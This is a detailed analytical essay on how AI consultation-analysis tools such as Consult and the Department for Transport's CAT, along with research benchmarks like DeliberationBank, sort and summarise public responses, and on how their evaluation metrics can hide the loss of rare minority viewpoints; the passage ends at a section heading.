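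Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 for courts with several judges, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces a similar problem to the mathematician Poisson in 1837. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a starker example. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three reject the sacrifice.

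List and Pettit also proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No method of combining judgments that accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike can always produce a collective view that is both complete and consistent. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote on safety and fairness and deduce the rest from the results, in which case the firm adopts a plan that two thirds of its employees reject. Or it can endorse only what a very large majority supports. With three questions, that majority must be more than two thirds, so the firm's employees would collectively have no opinion on any of them.

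The theorem applies to groups that need a single collective view. A summary does not have to give one, and can describe the three groups separately. But any summariser working from the majority figures might write "Employees consider the plan safe and fair but reject it", a combination of views that no employee in the example holds.

Even without such a sentence, the separate counts leave wide uncertainty about how many people hold two views at once. If 200 of the 300 employees call the plan safe and 200 call it fair, anywhere from 100 to 200 could think it is both. Support for the plan could therefore be one third or two thirds. An analyst can settle this by counting combinations of themes, because the tool's full results still link each response to all of its themes. But there are soon too many combinations to report. The Department for Transport's consultation on booking driving tests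 drew about 25,600 responses per question and had about 16 main themes per question, which allows 65,536 combinations.

### The limits of a reader's attention

Reading every response would not prevent such losses either, because governments now receive more information than any person could absorb, as Reboot Democracy points out. Officials who used the Department for Transport's tool took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses to check its themes against the responses. At that pace, a board member would need about 27 hours for the firm's 1,000 responses and over 1,300 hours for the Water Commission's 50,000. Reading alone would be faster, since the officials were also checking and rewording themes. The department thinks its tool probably reduces the errors that tired people make, although it did not measure fatigue.

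Even a board member who read all 1,000 responses would remember only a few points by the meeting. Those points would in effect be a summary, and nobody could check what it left out. A careful written summary may well preserve more.

Civil servants have long used something between the two. Colson and Geeson found that most policy leads worked from a written summary backed by a grid with two or three lines on every response. Such a grid loses detail from each response but leaves no respondent out. For the firm, it would run to 2,000 or 3,000 lines, which a board would be more likely to search than to read.

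Separate readers have one advantage over a shared summary, because they forget different things. If eight board members each read all the responses, and each has an independent one in three chance of remembering the handover of faults, the chance that at least one raises it at the meeting is about 96%. That figure is too high, because all eight would probably skim the same dull pages. But if they all read one summary that omits the handover, none will learn about it from that summary.

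## Sorting responses into themes

A short summary would leave things out even if nobody made a mistake, but the tools that sort responses can also lose a point by accident at several stages. Consult and the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) work in much the same way. They list candidate themes, merge them into a codebook, give the codebook to officials to approve, map the themes to responses and count the results. A point missing from the codebook is seldom recovered, because mapping and counting both depend on the codebook.

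### Listing candidate themes

Consult first adds background on the proposal to the consultation question it gives the language model. According to *Consult*, the government's published record of the tool, a model then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software then fills each batch with responses that have the same label.

Sorting responses by stance can make the model more likely to list a rare objection, because the objection comes up more often within a batch. In the invented firm, the 40 maintenance workers who worry about the handover of faults are 4% of all employees but 14% of the 290 opponents. A random batch of 50 responses would contain about two of their comments, while a batch of 50 opponents would contain about seven. But this works only if the stance labels are right, and in an early test they matched a senior policy adviser's judgement about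 85% of the time. A maintenance worker who wrote "fine by me as long as we keep the overlap" could easily be labelled a supporter and put in a batch where nobody else mentions the overlap.

CAT runs the same responses through Google's Gemini models several times, in a new random order each time, and pools the themes from every run. If one run had a 50% chance of listing the handover, five independent runs would list it at least once 97% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since closely related models tend to overlook the same things.

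### Merging candidates into a codebook

The batches produce many near-duplicate themes, so both tools use a model to merge them. Consult's record describes the result as a "much smaller master list". At the firm, merging could combine candidates such as fault reports, tool storage, parking and canteen hours into a theme as vague as "operational concerns".

Making the labels neutral can remove more detail. "Faults will go unreported" could become "communication between crews", a theme that would also fit a response from an employee who expects a merged shift to communicate better.

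A trial in Scotland suggests that merging themes removes real points. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on the Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers often had to label a response "Other" because no theme in the codebook fitted it. When they went back to these responses, they felt that the longer list of themes from before the merging had covered most of the missing points. This was an impression rather than a count, and the reviewers had edited the short list themselves, so the software may not have caused all of the losses. The team that built the tool has since changed the procedure. In a later trial for the Department for Work and Pensions, officials chose themes from a long list (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

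The Department for Transport directly measured how many themes reach the codebook when CAT is used. It compared CAT's themes with 165 themes that people had drawn up for 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. CAT found 124 of them, so its recall, the share of the themes really present that a tool finds, was 75%. Recall ranged from 57% to 85% on individual questions. Precision, the share of the tool's themes that are correct, was only 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret. The unmatched themes could be points that people had missed, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions of the model, and the evaluation did not separate these. Even the 75% is approximate, because a language model judged which themes matched and made some errors.

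### Approval by officials

Officials can correct the codebook before the tool uses it. In Scotland, policy staff read the short and long lists with a few example responses for each theme, and asked for themes to be merged, split, added or reworded. They made some useful changes, such as replacing a theme about "all protected characteristics" with a separate theme for each characteristic. But they found the work exhausting, partly because nobody could edit the themes after sign-off and they feared the themes had to be perfect. Afterwards they thought they should have changed the original themes less.

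The examples were a weak safeguard against missing themes. Reviewers initially saw three examples for each theme and later, at their own request, ten. But reading more comments about family time would not show them that a theme about machine faults was missing.

CAT's users also read a random sample of the raw responses, which can reveal a missing theme. If there are 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, the department's calculator suggests reading 120 out of 5,000 responses. This gives about 95% confidence that every theme appears in the sample at least once. But a sample of 120 would miss a point made by 50 of the 5,000 people about 30% of the time, and a point made by five people about 89% of the time. Officials can read more responses if new themes keep turning up, but the sample wouldn't show that a very rare point was missing.

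### Matching themes to responses

Once officials have approved the codebook, the tool matches each response to the themes in it. CAT uses several models for this and assigns a theme only if a majority of them agree. The department found that this voting improved the results, especially the ranking of themes by frequency.

Taking a majority vote among several models corrects an occasional mistake by one of them, but it finds even fewer of the comments about a theme that most of the models miss. If three models work independently and each recognises a theme in 70% of the comments about it, a majority vote will find 78% of those comments, but if each recognises it in only 30%, the vote will find 22%.

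Evaluators of both tools score the mapping with F1, which combines precision and recall. For each response, they treat a human reviewer's themes as correct and calculate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an employee writes about pay and the handover, and the tool finds only pay. The one theme it assigned is correct, so precision is 1, but it found only half of the themes, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 0.67, below the ordinary average of 0.75, because the formula gives more weight to the lower number. The evaluators average these scores over all the responses.

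In the Scottish trial the average was 0.76, and reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. They added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, so the tool missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them.

It was particularly poor at flagging gaps in the codebook:

| Label | Times the tool used it | Times reviewers used it |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 47 | 793 |
| "No Reason Given" | 1,086 | 723 |

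In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". The tool had recorded those people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had given one. If the firm's codebook had no theme for the handover, the 40 maintenance workers could also be recorded as giving no reason.

Not all 793 uses of "Other" were lost arguments, because reviewers also used the label for general disapproval and sometimes by mistake, when they had overlooked a theme that fit. Even so, a commissioner who relied on the tool's count of 47 uses would have concluded that the codebook was almost complete.

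CAT made the opposite kind of error, adding themes that people hadn't assigned more often than it missed ones they had. In a blind test, in which people had mapped the same responses to themes without seeing CAT's answers, its recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.71, with an average F1 of 0.75. Researchers who checked it in live use said it could "read too much between the lines" by assigning themes that a response only hinted at.

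In the blind test, CAT used a codebook that people had written, so its score of 0.75 does not reflect the themes it would have failed to find by itself. When a model does both stages, errors in finding themes add to errors in mapping responses to them. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which a model drew up its own themes and then mapped responses to them. The best F1 was 0.45, measured against data that people had both themed and mapped.

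### What a good average can hide

Suppose the tool sorts 960 of the firm's 1,000 comments perfectly but finds no theme in the 40 about the handover. The 960 score 1 each and the 40 score 0, so the average F1 is 0.96, even though recall for the safety theme is zero. Neither tool has achieved an average that high in a published trial.

The same loss can produce an even better score:

| What happens to the 40 comments | Average F1 | Recall for the safety theme |
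|---|---|---|
| The tool assigns no theme | 0.96 | 0 |
| The comments also mention pay, and the tool finds only that | 0.99 | 0 |
| The codebook has no safety theme, and the tool and the reviewers both leave the comments blank | 1.00 | Not measured |

In the last row, Consult's evaluators would drop the 40 comments from the calculation, because F1 is undefined when neither side has assigned a theme. CAT's evaluators would score each of them 1. Either way, mapping can get a perfect score even when the codebook has a serious gap.

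Evaluators could reveal the loss in the first two rows by scoring each theme separately. If recall is 1 for three of the firm's themes and 0 for the fourth, the average is 0.75, but the separate scores show which theme was missed. Comparing groups of people is a poor substitute, because people who share a rare reason may have nothing else in common. CAT's evaluation found no consistent gap in accuracy between demographic groups, but that doesn't rule out lower accuracy on rare reasons.

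Simple percentage agreement is even less sensitive than average F1. CAT agreed with people in its blind test on 93% of decisions about whether a theme was present. But most themes are absent from most responses, so a tool can score well by assigning few themes. A tool that never assigned the handover theme would be right about that theme for 96% of the firm's employees.

Makinson and colleagues also checked whether the tool ranked the themes by frequency in the same order as the reviewers did. On average, a theme's rank differed by about one place or less. This is good evidence that the tool works for a decision maker who wants to know the most common points.

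The rank order of themes shows very little about how accurately the tool identifies rare ones. In Question 2 of the Scottish consultation, the rarest of ten themes ranked tenth in both the tool's and the reviewers' counts, although the tool counted it 6 times and the reviewers 10 times. The published record of changes shows that the reviewers removed one of the tool's six responses and added five it had missed, so the tool had found only half of the ten. The theme would still have ranked tenth if the tool had found none of them. The tool found 11 of the 12 responses for the next-rarest theme, so rarity alone does not explain the errors.

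The DWP trial was far larger, with 125 reviewers checking nearly 88,000 answers to a consultation on health and disability benefits. The average F1 was 0.816. However, the ranking check excluded every theme below 5% of responses, because small errors in a small count can move a theme several places. This was sensible for testing rankings, but it meant the check could not reveal problems with rare themes.

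The reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", meaning that the response made a point that was not in the codebook. The evaluation reasonably takes this low figure as reassurance that the codebook had not missed any common theme. But a codebook can miss a less common theme and still get a low figure. If reviewers at the firm marked all 40 safety comments "None of the above", the figure would be 4%, slightly lower than DWP's.

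CAT prints a confidence interval beside each theme's share of responses. To calculate it, CAT draws 1,000 random resamples from the sorted responses and recalculates the share each time. The interval shows how much the share might vary with a different but similar set of respondents, but readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error on the sorting. If CAT has assigned no responses to a theme, every resample gives zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

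The department had hoped to use the models' own probabilities to flag likely errors, but the models assigned a probability close to 100% to every answer it tested, including the wrong ones.

### Counting and reporting

An error in mapping responses to themes usually matters less than a missing theme. An official who sees a problem listed with 20 responses instead of 40 still knows it exists and can read the comments. For similar reasons, the Department for Transport has staff check the codebook but makes a formal check of the mapping optional.

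The argument holds only if the theme stays in the report. When the water review asked people which outcome of the water system mattered most to them, 361 people explained their choice of "other". The Independent Water Commission (2025) listed the three most common themes in these answers in its interim summary and five in the final version. The smallest of the five appeared in 9% of the answers, or about 32. Officials could look up the rarer themes, but readers of the summary could not tell what they were.

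A rare point was more likely to reach the commission if it appeared in one of the long submissions from organisations, which the commission's experts read individually.

Combining different groups of respondents can also make a theme look less common. On the question of who should decide the priorities for the water system, 13,268 of the 14,756 answers came through a single campaign. Suppose 149 of the 1,488 people who responded directly had made a point that no campaign supporter made. That point would appear in 10% of the direct responses but only 1% of the combined total, far too low for a list of the top three themes.

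### Searching for rare themes separately

CAT keeps a separate list of "golden insights", so rare points do not have to compete with common themes for a place. Across the live exercises, reported recall was 90% for the 749 golden insights on the officials' final lists, and reported precision was 92%.

Those figures depend heavily on how the officials arrived at the 749. They started from CAT's list, deleted or reworded some entries, and added any missing ones they noticed in the responses they read. A golden insight that CAT overlooked therefore counted as a miss only if an official found it.

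In the consultation on booking driving tests, which supplied about half of the 749, officials added none, so the recorded recall was 100%. But if five of the roughly 25,600 people who answered a question made a point that CAT missed, an official who read 500 random responses would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, so CAT could have missed dozens of such points and still had a recorded recall of 100%.

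A call for evidence on net zero ports is a better test, because the team read every response, only about 34 per question. Recall was again 100%, this time for roughly 60 golden insights. However, the officials had still started from CAT's list, and a rare point is far easier to find among 34 responses than among 25,600. Recall was 84% on the Department for Transport's larger call for ideas about a national transport strategy.

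Nobody knows what share of rare points CAT finds in a large consultation. The human-made lists in the blind test did not distinguish rare themes from common ones, and the later check of theme mapping in the driving-test consultation covered only the main themes. The separate search is still a good idea, and it probably brings up many points that officials would otherwise never have seen.

Researchers could measure the tool's recall by adding invented responses that contain a known rare point and checking whether the tool lists it. Consult's developers have tested its theme generation on invented responses with known themes. Tests like these would probably overstate the tool's recall, though, because models in the study by Francis and colleagues did much better on artificial responses than on real ones.

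### How well people do the same work

People who build a codebook by hand seldom read everything first. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends starting from 100 to 200 responses. If a theme appears in a share *p* of responses, a random sample of *n* responses will miss it with a probability of about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A sample of 150 therefore has about a 22% chance (0.99<sup>150</sup>) of missing a theme that appears in 1% of responses. In the driving-test consultation, that 1% would have been about 256 people.

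The chance of missing a theme as common as the handover, at 4%, is only about 0.2%. Careful analysts also add themes when they find new points later. The manual method is weaker than the tools at catching points rarer than 4%.

People also disagree about which themes a response contains. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided what the right labels were. The two advisers each matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of responses and Consult did so on 62%, but the two advisers matched each other on only 62%. They also made clerical errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases (2.4%). That error rate matters when a theme appears in only 4% of responses.

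The tests of CAT suggest that how well it compares with people depends on who the people are. The evaluation measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On most of the questions, the people were paid online workers, who agreed with one another slightly less than CAT agreed with them. But on one question from the transport strategy exercise, the department's own researchers worked without seeing CAT's answers. Their kappa with each other was 0.77, while CAT's with them was 0.60. This is a single question with 50 responses, so it is only a hint that trained analysts are still better.

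The best-known comparison comes from the Independent Water Commission exercise. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, whereas the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tool had two chances to find a match on each response and each group had only one.

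*Insights*, the online collection where the tool's developers summarise their evaluations, gives a fairer figure. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is still higher than 55%. The F1 scores were also higher between the tool and each group (0.79 and 0.82) than between the groups (0.74).

### Reviewers who see the tool's answer first

Even the fairer comparison is biased towards the tool, because the experts were editing its suggestions. People tend to stay close to the first answer they are shown, even when they would have given a different one unprompted, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

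The procedure would favour the tool even if reviewers did not anchor on its suggestions. Suppose two reviewers start from the same suggestions, and each changes a random 30% of them in their own way. Each reviewer matches the tool on 70% of responses, but they match each other on only the 49% that neither changed. The tool seems to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, however good or bad its suggestions were.

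The water figures fit this pattern. One group left 64% of the tool's answers unchanged, the other left 69%, and at least one group did so for 83%, so both must have left the same 50% or so unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55% of responses, which means that in nearly all the cases where they agreed, both had accepted the tool's answer. In about 5% of responses, both rejected it and chose the same alternative, and these are probably the tool's clearest mistakes.

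CAT's results also improved when people saw its answers. Recall for main themes rose from 75% in the blind test to 90% in live use, and average F1 for mapping rose from 0.75 to 0.93. People may have been anchoring on those answers, a risk the Department for Transport acknowledges. The improvement may also have come from other differences, since the live exercises covered different consultations, some exercises used newer models, and the reviewers knew the policy area.

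A survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, which the department also used as a live test, suggests that people agree with CAT more after editing its answers. In the survey, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.75, close to the 0.77 in the transport strategy exercise. But CAT's kappa with a reviewer who had edited its answers was 0.92, compared with 0.60 when the researchers had worked without them.

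The DWP trial shows how much the set-up can affect measured agreement. Consult also sorted responses from a campaign website, and in the first phase its F1 against two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the second phase, with a single reviewer per response, its F1 was about 0.86. Policy experts had given feedback on the themes between the phases, which may have made them easier to apply. Anchoring cannot easily explain the rise, because reviewers saw the tool's suggestions in both phases. Better themes may also explain some of the tool's lead in the trial's main comparison, which sets its second-phase F1 of 0.816 against a first-phase F1 of 0.710 between reviewers.

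Reviewers in these trials did check the tool's work. In Scotland they changed the themes assigned to 40% of responses, and they spent longer on long responses, although the median time was only 23 seconds. They added themes twice as often as they removed them, so they were looking for points the tool had missed. But if the codebook lacked a theme, the only box they could tick for it at that stage was "Other".

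The DWP trial could have measured anchoring with fairly little extra work. Two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses, and both saw the tool's answer. If one of them, chosen at random, had worked from a blank form, the difference between their answers would have shown how much seeing the tool's answer influenced reviewers. For the codebook, officials could read their sample and write down their own themes before opening the tool's list. They would still miss most of the very rare points, but would be less likely to overlook a missing theme just because the tool's list looked complete.

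## Written summaries and the coverage of minority positions

An official can check a table of themes row by row, but anyone who wants to know whether a written summary includes the maintenance workers' point about the handover of faults has to search the prose. The summary may cover the point only partly. If it mentions "operational concerns", for example, it alludes to the problem but wouldn't tell the board much about it. Researchers who study written summaries therefore score how fully each opinion is covered, and for thousands of opinions they need a great many judges, human or automated.

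### Asking people whether their view is there

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked Americans ten questions, each answered by 300 different people. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then summarised the 3,000 answers in batches of various sizes, producing 750 summaries.

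Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people assigned to each summary. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, on a five-point scale from ignoring it to including all of it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and they compared it with a second summary.

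None of these judges had written the answers that the models summarised, so a low rating could mean either that the model had dropped the judge's view or that nobody in the batch had expressed it. If 4% of people hold a view, about two thirds of random batches of ten will not contain it. The ratings therefore measure how well a summary represents someone from the same population, which is slightly different from how well it represents the people who wrote the answers.

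### Training software to judge coverage

The researchers also wanted to test 18 models on batches of 10 to 300 opinions and score every summary against every opinion in its batch, which takes nearly 700,000 scores. They trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to imitate the human judges, using 80% of the judgments for training and the rest for testing. Its input is the question, one opinion and the summary, and its output is a set of scores between 0 and 1. At about 0.03 seconds per item, it could produce all the scores in about six hours. Most of the general-purpose models they tried as judges took more than eight seconds per item, so scoring the items one after another would have taken about two months.

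DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores on judgments it had not seen. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the cases in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The best general-purpose model in that comparison had a correlation of about 0.20. GPT-5 came closer after the researchers gave it five worked examples, with a correlation of 0.37 for coverage alone, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

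A correlation of around 0.5 means the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest is noise that no judge could predict, because each rating came from only one person, and two people with the same opinion may well rate the same summary differently. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of scores, so a judge like this can still be useful for comparing groups, but it is much too noisy to determine whether a summary covers one particular respondent's opinion. If the judge consistently scores some kinds of opinion too low, averaging more scores will not correct this.

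DeliberationJudge also works far less well on new subjects. Its correlation with people's coverage ratings fell to 0.20 on two questions it had not been trained on, about phones in schools and flexible working. A transport department that wanted to use it on a consultation about driving tests would first need to collect ratings from people on that subject, which removes much of the saving.

### Two kinds of minority

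To see how the models treated minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the US economy and society, and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who said yes as the minority and grouped those who said no with those who were unsure.

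Every model covered the self-described minority less well. The gap in coverage scores was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the small number of self-described minority opinions on tariffs, which would have made them easier to overlook.

But people can be wrong about what others think. A maintenance worker at the invented firm might say his opinion is common, since 250 colleagues also oppose the merger, without realising that hardly anybody outside his crew has mentioned machine faults. People in the majority can also think they are in the minority, for instance if the newspapers oppose their view.

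The researchers therefore also looked for opinions that were unusual in content. Software represented each opinion's meaning as a list of numbers and picked out the opinions whose numbers were far from the rest. The models covered these opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. When the researchers repeated the test on all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

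The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Apparently most people who thought they disagreed with most of the country wrote fairly ordinary things, and most people who wrote unusual things did not think of themselves as a minority.

The search for unusual content is closer to what the firm's board needs, because it might well find 40 comments about machine faults among 960 about family time, pay and information. It would also find irrelevant comments, such as an employee's complaint about parking. A good summary of opinions on shifts may leave that complaint out, so some gap in the coverage of unusual opinions is desirable. Nobody knows how much of the 0.036 gap comes from such omissions.

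### The size of the gaps

The 0.08 gap on tariffs is larger than it looks. The five-point ratings fill only the middle half of the 0-to-1 scale, from 0.25 to 0.75, because the researchers left room at both ends for the comparisons between summaries. One rating point is therefore worth 0.125, and the gap on tariffs is about two thirds of a point. The gap on AI is about a sixth of a point, and the gaps for unusual opinions are between a quarter and a third.

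Of the 18 models, GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score, 0.622, and a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a phone had the lowest, 0.550. This score averages coverage with the other three qualities. Being in the self-described minority on tariffs was about as large a disadvantage as having the worst model, rather than the best, write the summary.

The researchers also point out that the average gap for unusual opinions is 34 times the gap for random groups. This ratio is good evidence that the gap is not due to chance, but it is a poor measure of the gap's size. The expected gap between two random groups is zero, so the measured gap between them would shrink towards zero with more data. The ratio could then grow to 100 or 1,000 without any change in how the models treat unusual opinions.

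An average also doesn't show how the loss is spread across individuals. Suppose everyone at the firm would give the summary a coverage rating of 4, except the 40 maintenance workers, who give it 1 because it omits the handover. The board then never learns about the faults, and the scores of the 290 opponents of the merger average 0.05 lower than everyone else's. The gap would be the same if the summary covered every reason and 120 of the opponents gave it 3 because they found it a little thin, but the board would then miss some detail about overtime rates. Gaps of the size measured in DeliberationBank could come from either case.

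The figures for unusual opinions may also be unreliable because they depend on DeliberationJudge, which was trained on a few thousand judgments containing few examples of any one unusual opinion. It may fail to detect such an opinion in a summary that includes it, and give a low score. The comparison with random groups would not reveal this error, because those groups consist mostly of ordinary opinions. There is some reason to suspect an error, because the largest and smallest gaps differ by less than 0.01, whereas one would expect the best models to be noticeably better than the worst at picking up unusual points. A flaw in the shared judge could produce this narrow range, but so could a habit common to all language models.

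Researchers could use the human judgments to test this by checking whether judges who wrote unusual opinions gave the summaries lower ratings. They could also add a point from an unusual opinion to a summary by hand and check whether DeliberationJudge's score for that opinion rose.

The models were told to write an overall summary of the comments, using percentages instead of absolute numbers, and their instructions did not mention rare views. The gaps therefore show what models do by default, and better instructions may reduce them. All 18 models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be different for the models that organisations use now. A department would have to test its current model to find out how large its gaps are.

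### The order and number of responses

If a model gives more weight to the beginning of a long list than to the middle, people whose comments happen to come early have an advantage. Versions of the DeliberationBank study differ on whether this happens. The latest version's introduction still lists order bias as a finding, but its analysis, which is more reliable than the introduction, found none.

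For that analysis, two models, GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen3, summarised the first 500 and then all 1,000 of the opinions on tariffs and on AI. The researchers averaged the coverage scores of each successive group of 20 opinions and found no consistent trend, so they concluded that an opinion's place in the list was not a major source of bias.

This is reassuring about common opinions, but the result was almost inevitable. The 600 employees who mention family time would be spread over the whole list, so a model that ignored the second half would still cover their point from the first. Only rare points can lose much coverage because of their position, and they have little effect on an average of 20 opinions. A stronger test would move a single comment about machine faults from the top of the list to the middle and then to the bottom, keep everything else the same, and record how often the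 summary mentions it. Shuffling the responses before each run, as the Department for Transport's tool does, reduces the risk even if nobody measures it.

The results on the number of responses have a similar problem. Average scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100 and then levelled off. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* interprets this as a failure to make use of larger inputs. That may be right, but the scores could also have levelled off because a random batch of 100 already contains almost every common opinion. A further 200 responses would then not improve the coverage of most people, even if the model used them perfectly. The additional responses would add rarer points, which barely affect the average.

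Scores were also higher on tipping and on real-name registration for social media, where opinions were concentrated, than on the open question about internet influencers, where opinions were more scattered. Eleven of the 18 models did better on two-sided questions than on open ones. This is a problem for consultations meant to collect people's reasons, because they usually ask open questions.

### A fair share of the summary

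Measuring a gap between groups does not define a fair summary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two standards of fairness in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. Under proportional representation, which they call ratio fairness, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the original text. Under equal representation, every group should get the same share.

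If all the firm's employees write comments of the same length and the summary has 100 words, the two standards lead to very different summaries:

| Reason given | Employees | Words under proportional representation | Words under equal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family time | 600 | 60 | 25 |
| Loss of pay | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Need for more information | 110 | 11 | 25 |
| Handover of faults | 40 | 4 | 25 |

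Twenty-five words are enough to explain how the crews pass on what they know, while four words only leave room for "some fear missed faults". If the summary also states how many people hold each view, the board will not mistake equal space for equal support.

Zhang and colleagues applied the proportional standard with some tolerance. They counted a group as underrepresented if its share of the summary was less than 0.8 times its share of the original, and a summary as unfair if it underrepresented any group. The maintenance workers would need at least 3.2 words. By this measure, about 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, with the reviews divided into five groups by star rating. The rate was 39% for restaurant reviews, which had three groups, and 97% for extracts from Supreme Court hearings, where each of up to ten speakers was a group. The rate depends so much on the kind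 of text and the number of groups that it means little by itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared human and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 sets of reviews, using three methods of matching each summary to the original reviews. Unfair summaries were more common among the human ones in four of the six comparisons, and among the model's in the other two, which both used the same matching method. With restaurant reviews and matching by shared words, 68% of the human summaries were unfair, against 21% of the model's. Condensing eight reviews for shoppers or diners is very different from analysing a consultation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human summary is the fair one.

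Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that proportional representation rewards repetition. In their example, 67% of a set of reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the other 33% are negative and divide evenly among four complaints. A summary that gives the positive reviews two thirds of its space has to repeat itself. They proposed counting the people a summary covers instead of the words it gives each group. One sentence about family time can cover all 600 supporters without repetition.

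Their measure, Equal Coverage, begins by splitting the summary into simple statements. A language model trained to recognise when one text implies another then estimates how likely each response is to support each statement. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the average of these probabilities for group *k*, *p* is the average for all respondents, and there are *K* groups, then

Equal Coverage = (|*p* − *p*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*p* − *p*<sub>K</sub>|) / *K*.

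Zero is perfectly fair, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose a summary of the firm's responses has three statements, on family time, pay and information, and each employee's comment clearly supports only the statement that matches it. Supporters of the merger and undecided employees each support one statement in three, so both groups average 0.333. Among the opponents, the 250 who mention pay support one statement and the 40 who mention faults support none, so the group averages 0.287. The average for the whole firm is 0.320. The score is (0.013 + 0.033 + 0.013)/3, or about 0.02.

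This is an excellent score for a summary that omits the safety point. If the analyst groups employees by reason instead of stance, the same summary scores 0.09, because the maintenance workers are now a separate group with an average of zero. The measure clearly detects the omission only if someone has already noticed that these workers are a group, and even then it may miss it. If all 40 had also mentioned pay, each would support the statement about pay and the score would be zero, although the board would still know nothing about the faults.

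Li and colleagues checked their measure, Equal Coverage, against people's judgment on 25 summaries of product reviews for which it and proportional representation gave different results. People's ratings fitted Equal Coverage better in 17 of the 25. This is modest support from a small test that covered only positive and negative reviews.

A second measure, Coverage Parity, tests whether a tool consistently covers some groups less well than others by averaging each group's shortfall over many summaries. If a tool covers opponents a little less well than supporters in every consultation, the averages will show the difference. Random errors of the same size would make individual summaries just as uneven, but would cancel out in the long run. The measure is useful to a department with dozens of consultations a year, but of little use to the maintenance workers, because the firm will decide about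 their shifts only once.

Li and colleagues applied these measures to 13 models and found that most favoured particular political leanings, stances or sentiments in each kind of text. The models had only 4 to 30 short documents to summarise. They came from generations such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which have long since been replaced, as have the models Zhang and colleagues tested. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the definitions of the measures apply to any summary.

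### Identical comments from different people

So far, the people covered poorly have been those with uncommon opinions. A model might also treat the same opinion differently depending on who appears to have written it. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an abstract from a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes an experiment with 10,000 comments on US federal rules. Language models summarised each comment first with no information about its writer, then with a profile that gave an age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. Only the profile changed between summaries of the same comment, so a systematic difference should come from the profile.

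Initial testing found that the summaries used gendered wording only for women, as in "She urges". The framing of criticism also shifted with the writer's political affiliation, and a criticism could appear as "incoherence" in one summary and a "strategic flaw" in another. The US government had authorised the models for federal use under FedRAMP, a programme that certifies security but does not examine fairness.

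The researchers measured the effect on a scale where 1 means that demographic information makes no difference, and the models averaged less than 0.5. They conclude in the abstract that citizens' voices receive less than half of equal representation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an index of changes in wording, emphasis and framing. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of anybody's points disappeared, and a decision maker might act the same way whether the summary says "she urges" or "the commenter urges". Language models also tend to word a summary differently each time, so the experiment needs a comparison with repeated summaries of the same comment and the same profile, which the abstract does not mention.

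The abstract's explanation is that models infer people's education from their writing style and favour professional language. This may be true, but the experiment as described cannot show it, because each comment's style stayed the same throughout the experiment and the models received the writer's education as part of the profile. To test the effect of style, the researchers would have to keep the argument the same and change how it is written.

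Some of the differences might be improvements. If a comment about machine faults comes with a note that its writer has maintained those machines for 20 years, a good summary would probably mention this, because it is a reason to believe him. The same fact is irrelevant to a comment about wanting to be home for dinner. An index that counts every effect of a profile as bias cannot distinguish useful context from prejudice, which people also sometimes find hard to do.

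### The transport department's test for demographic bias

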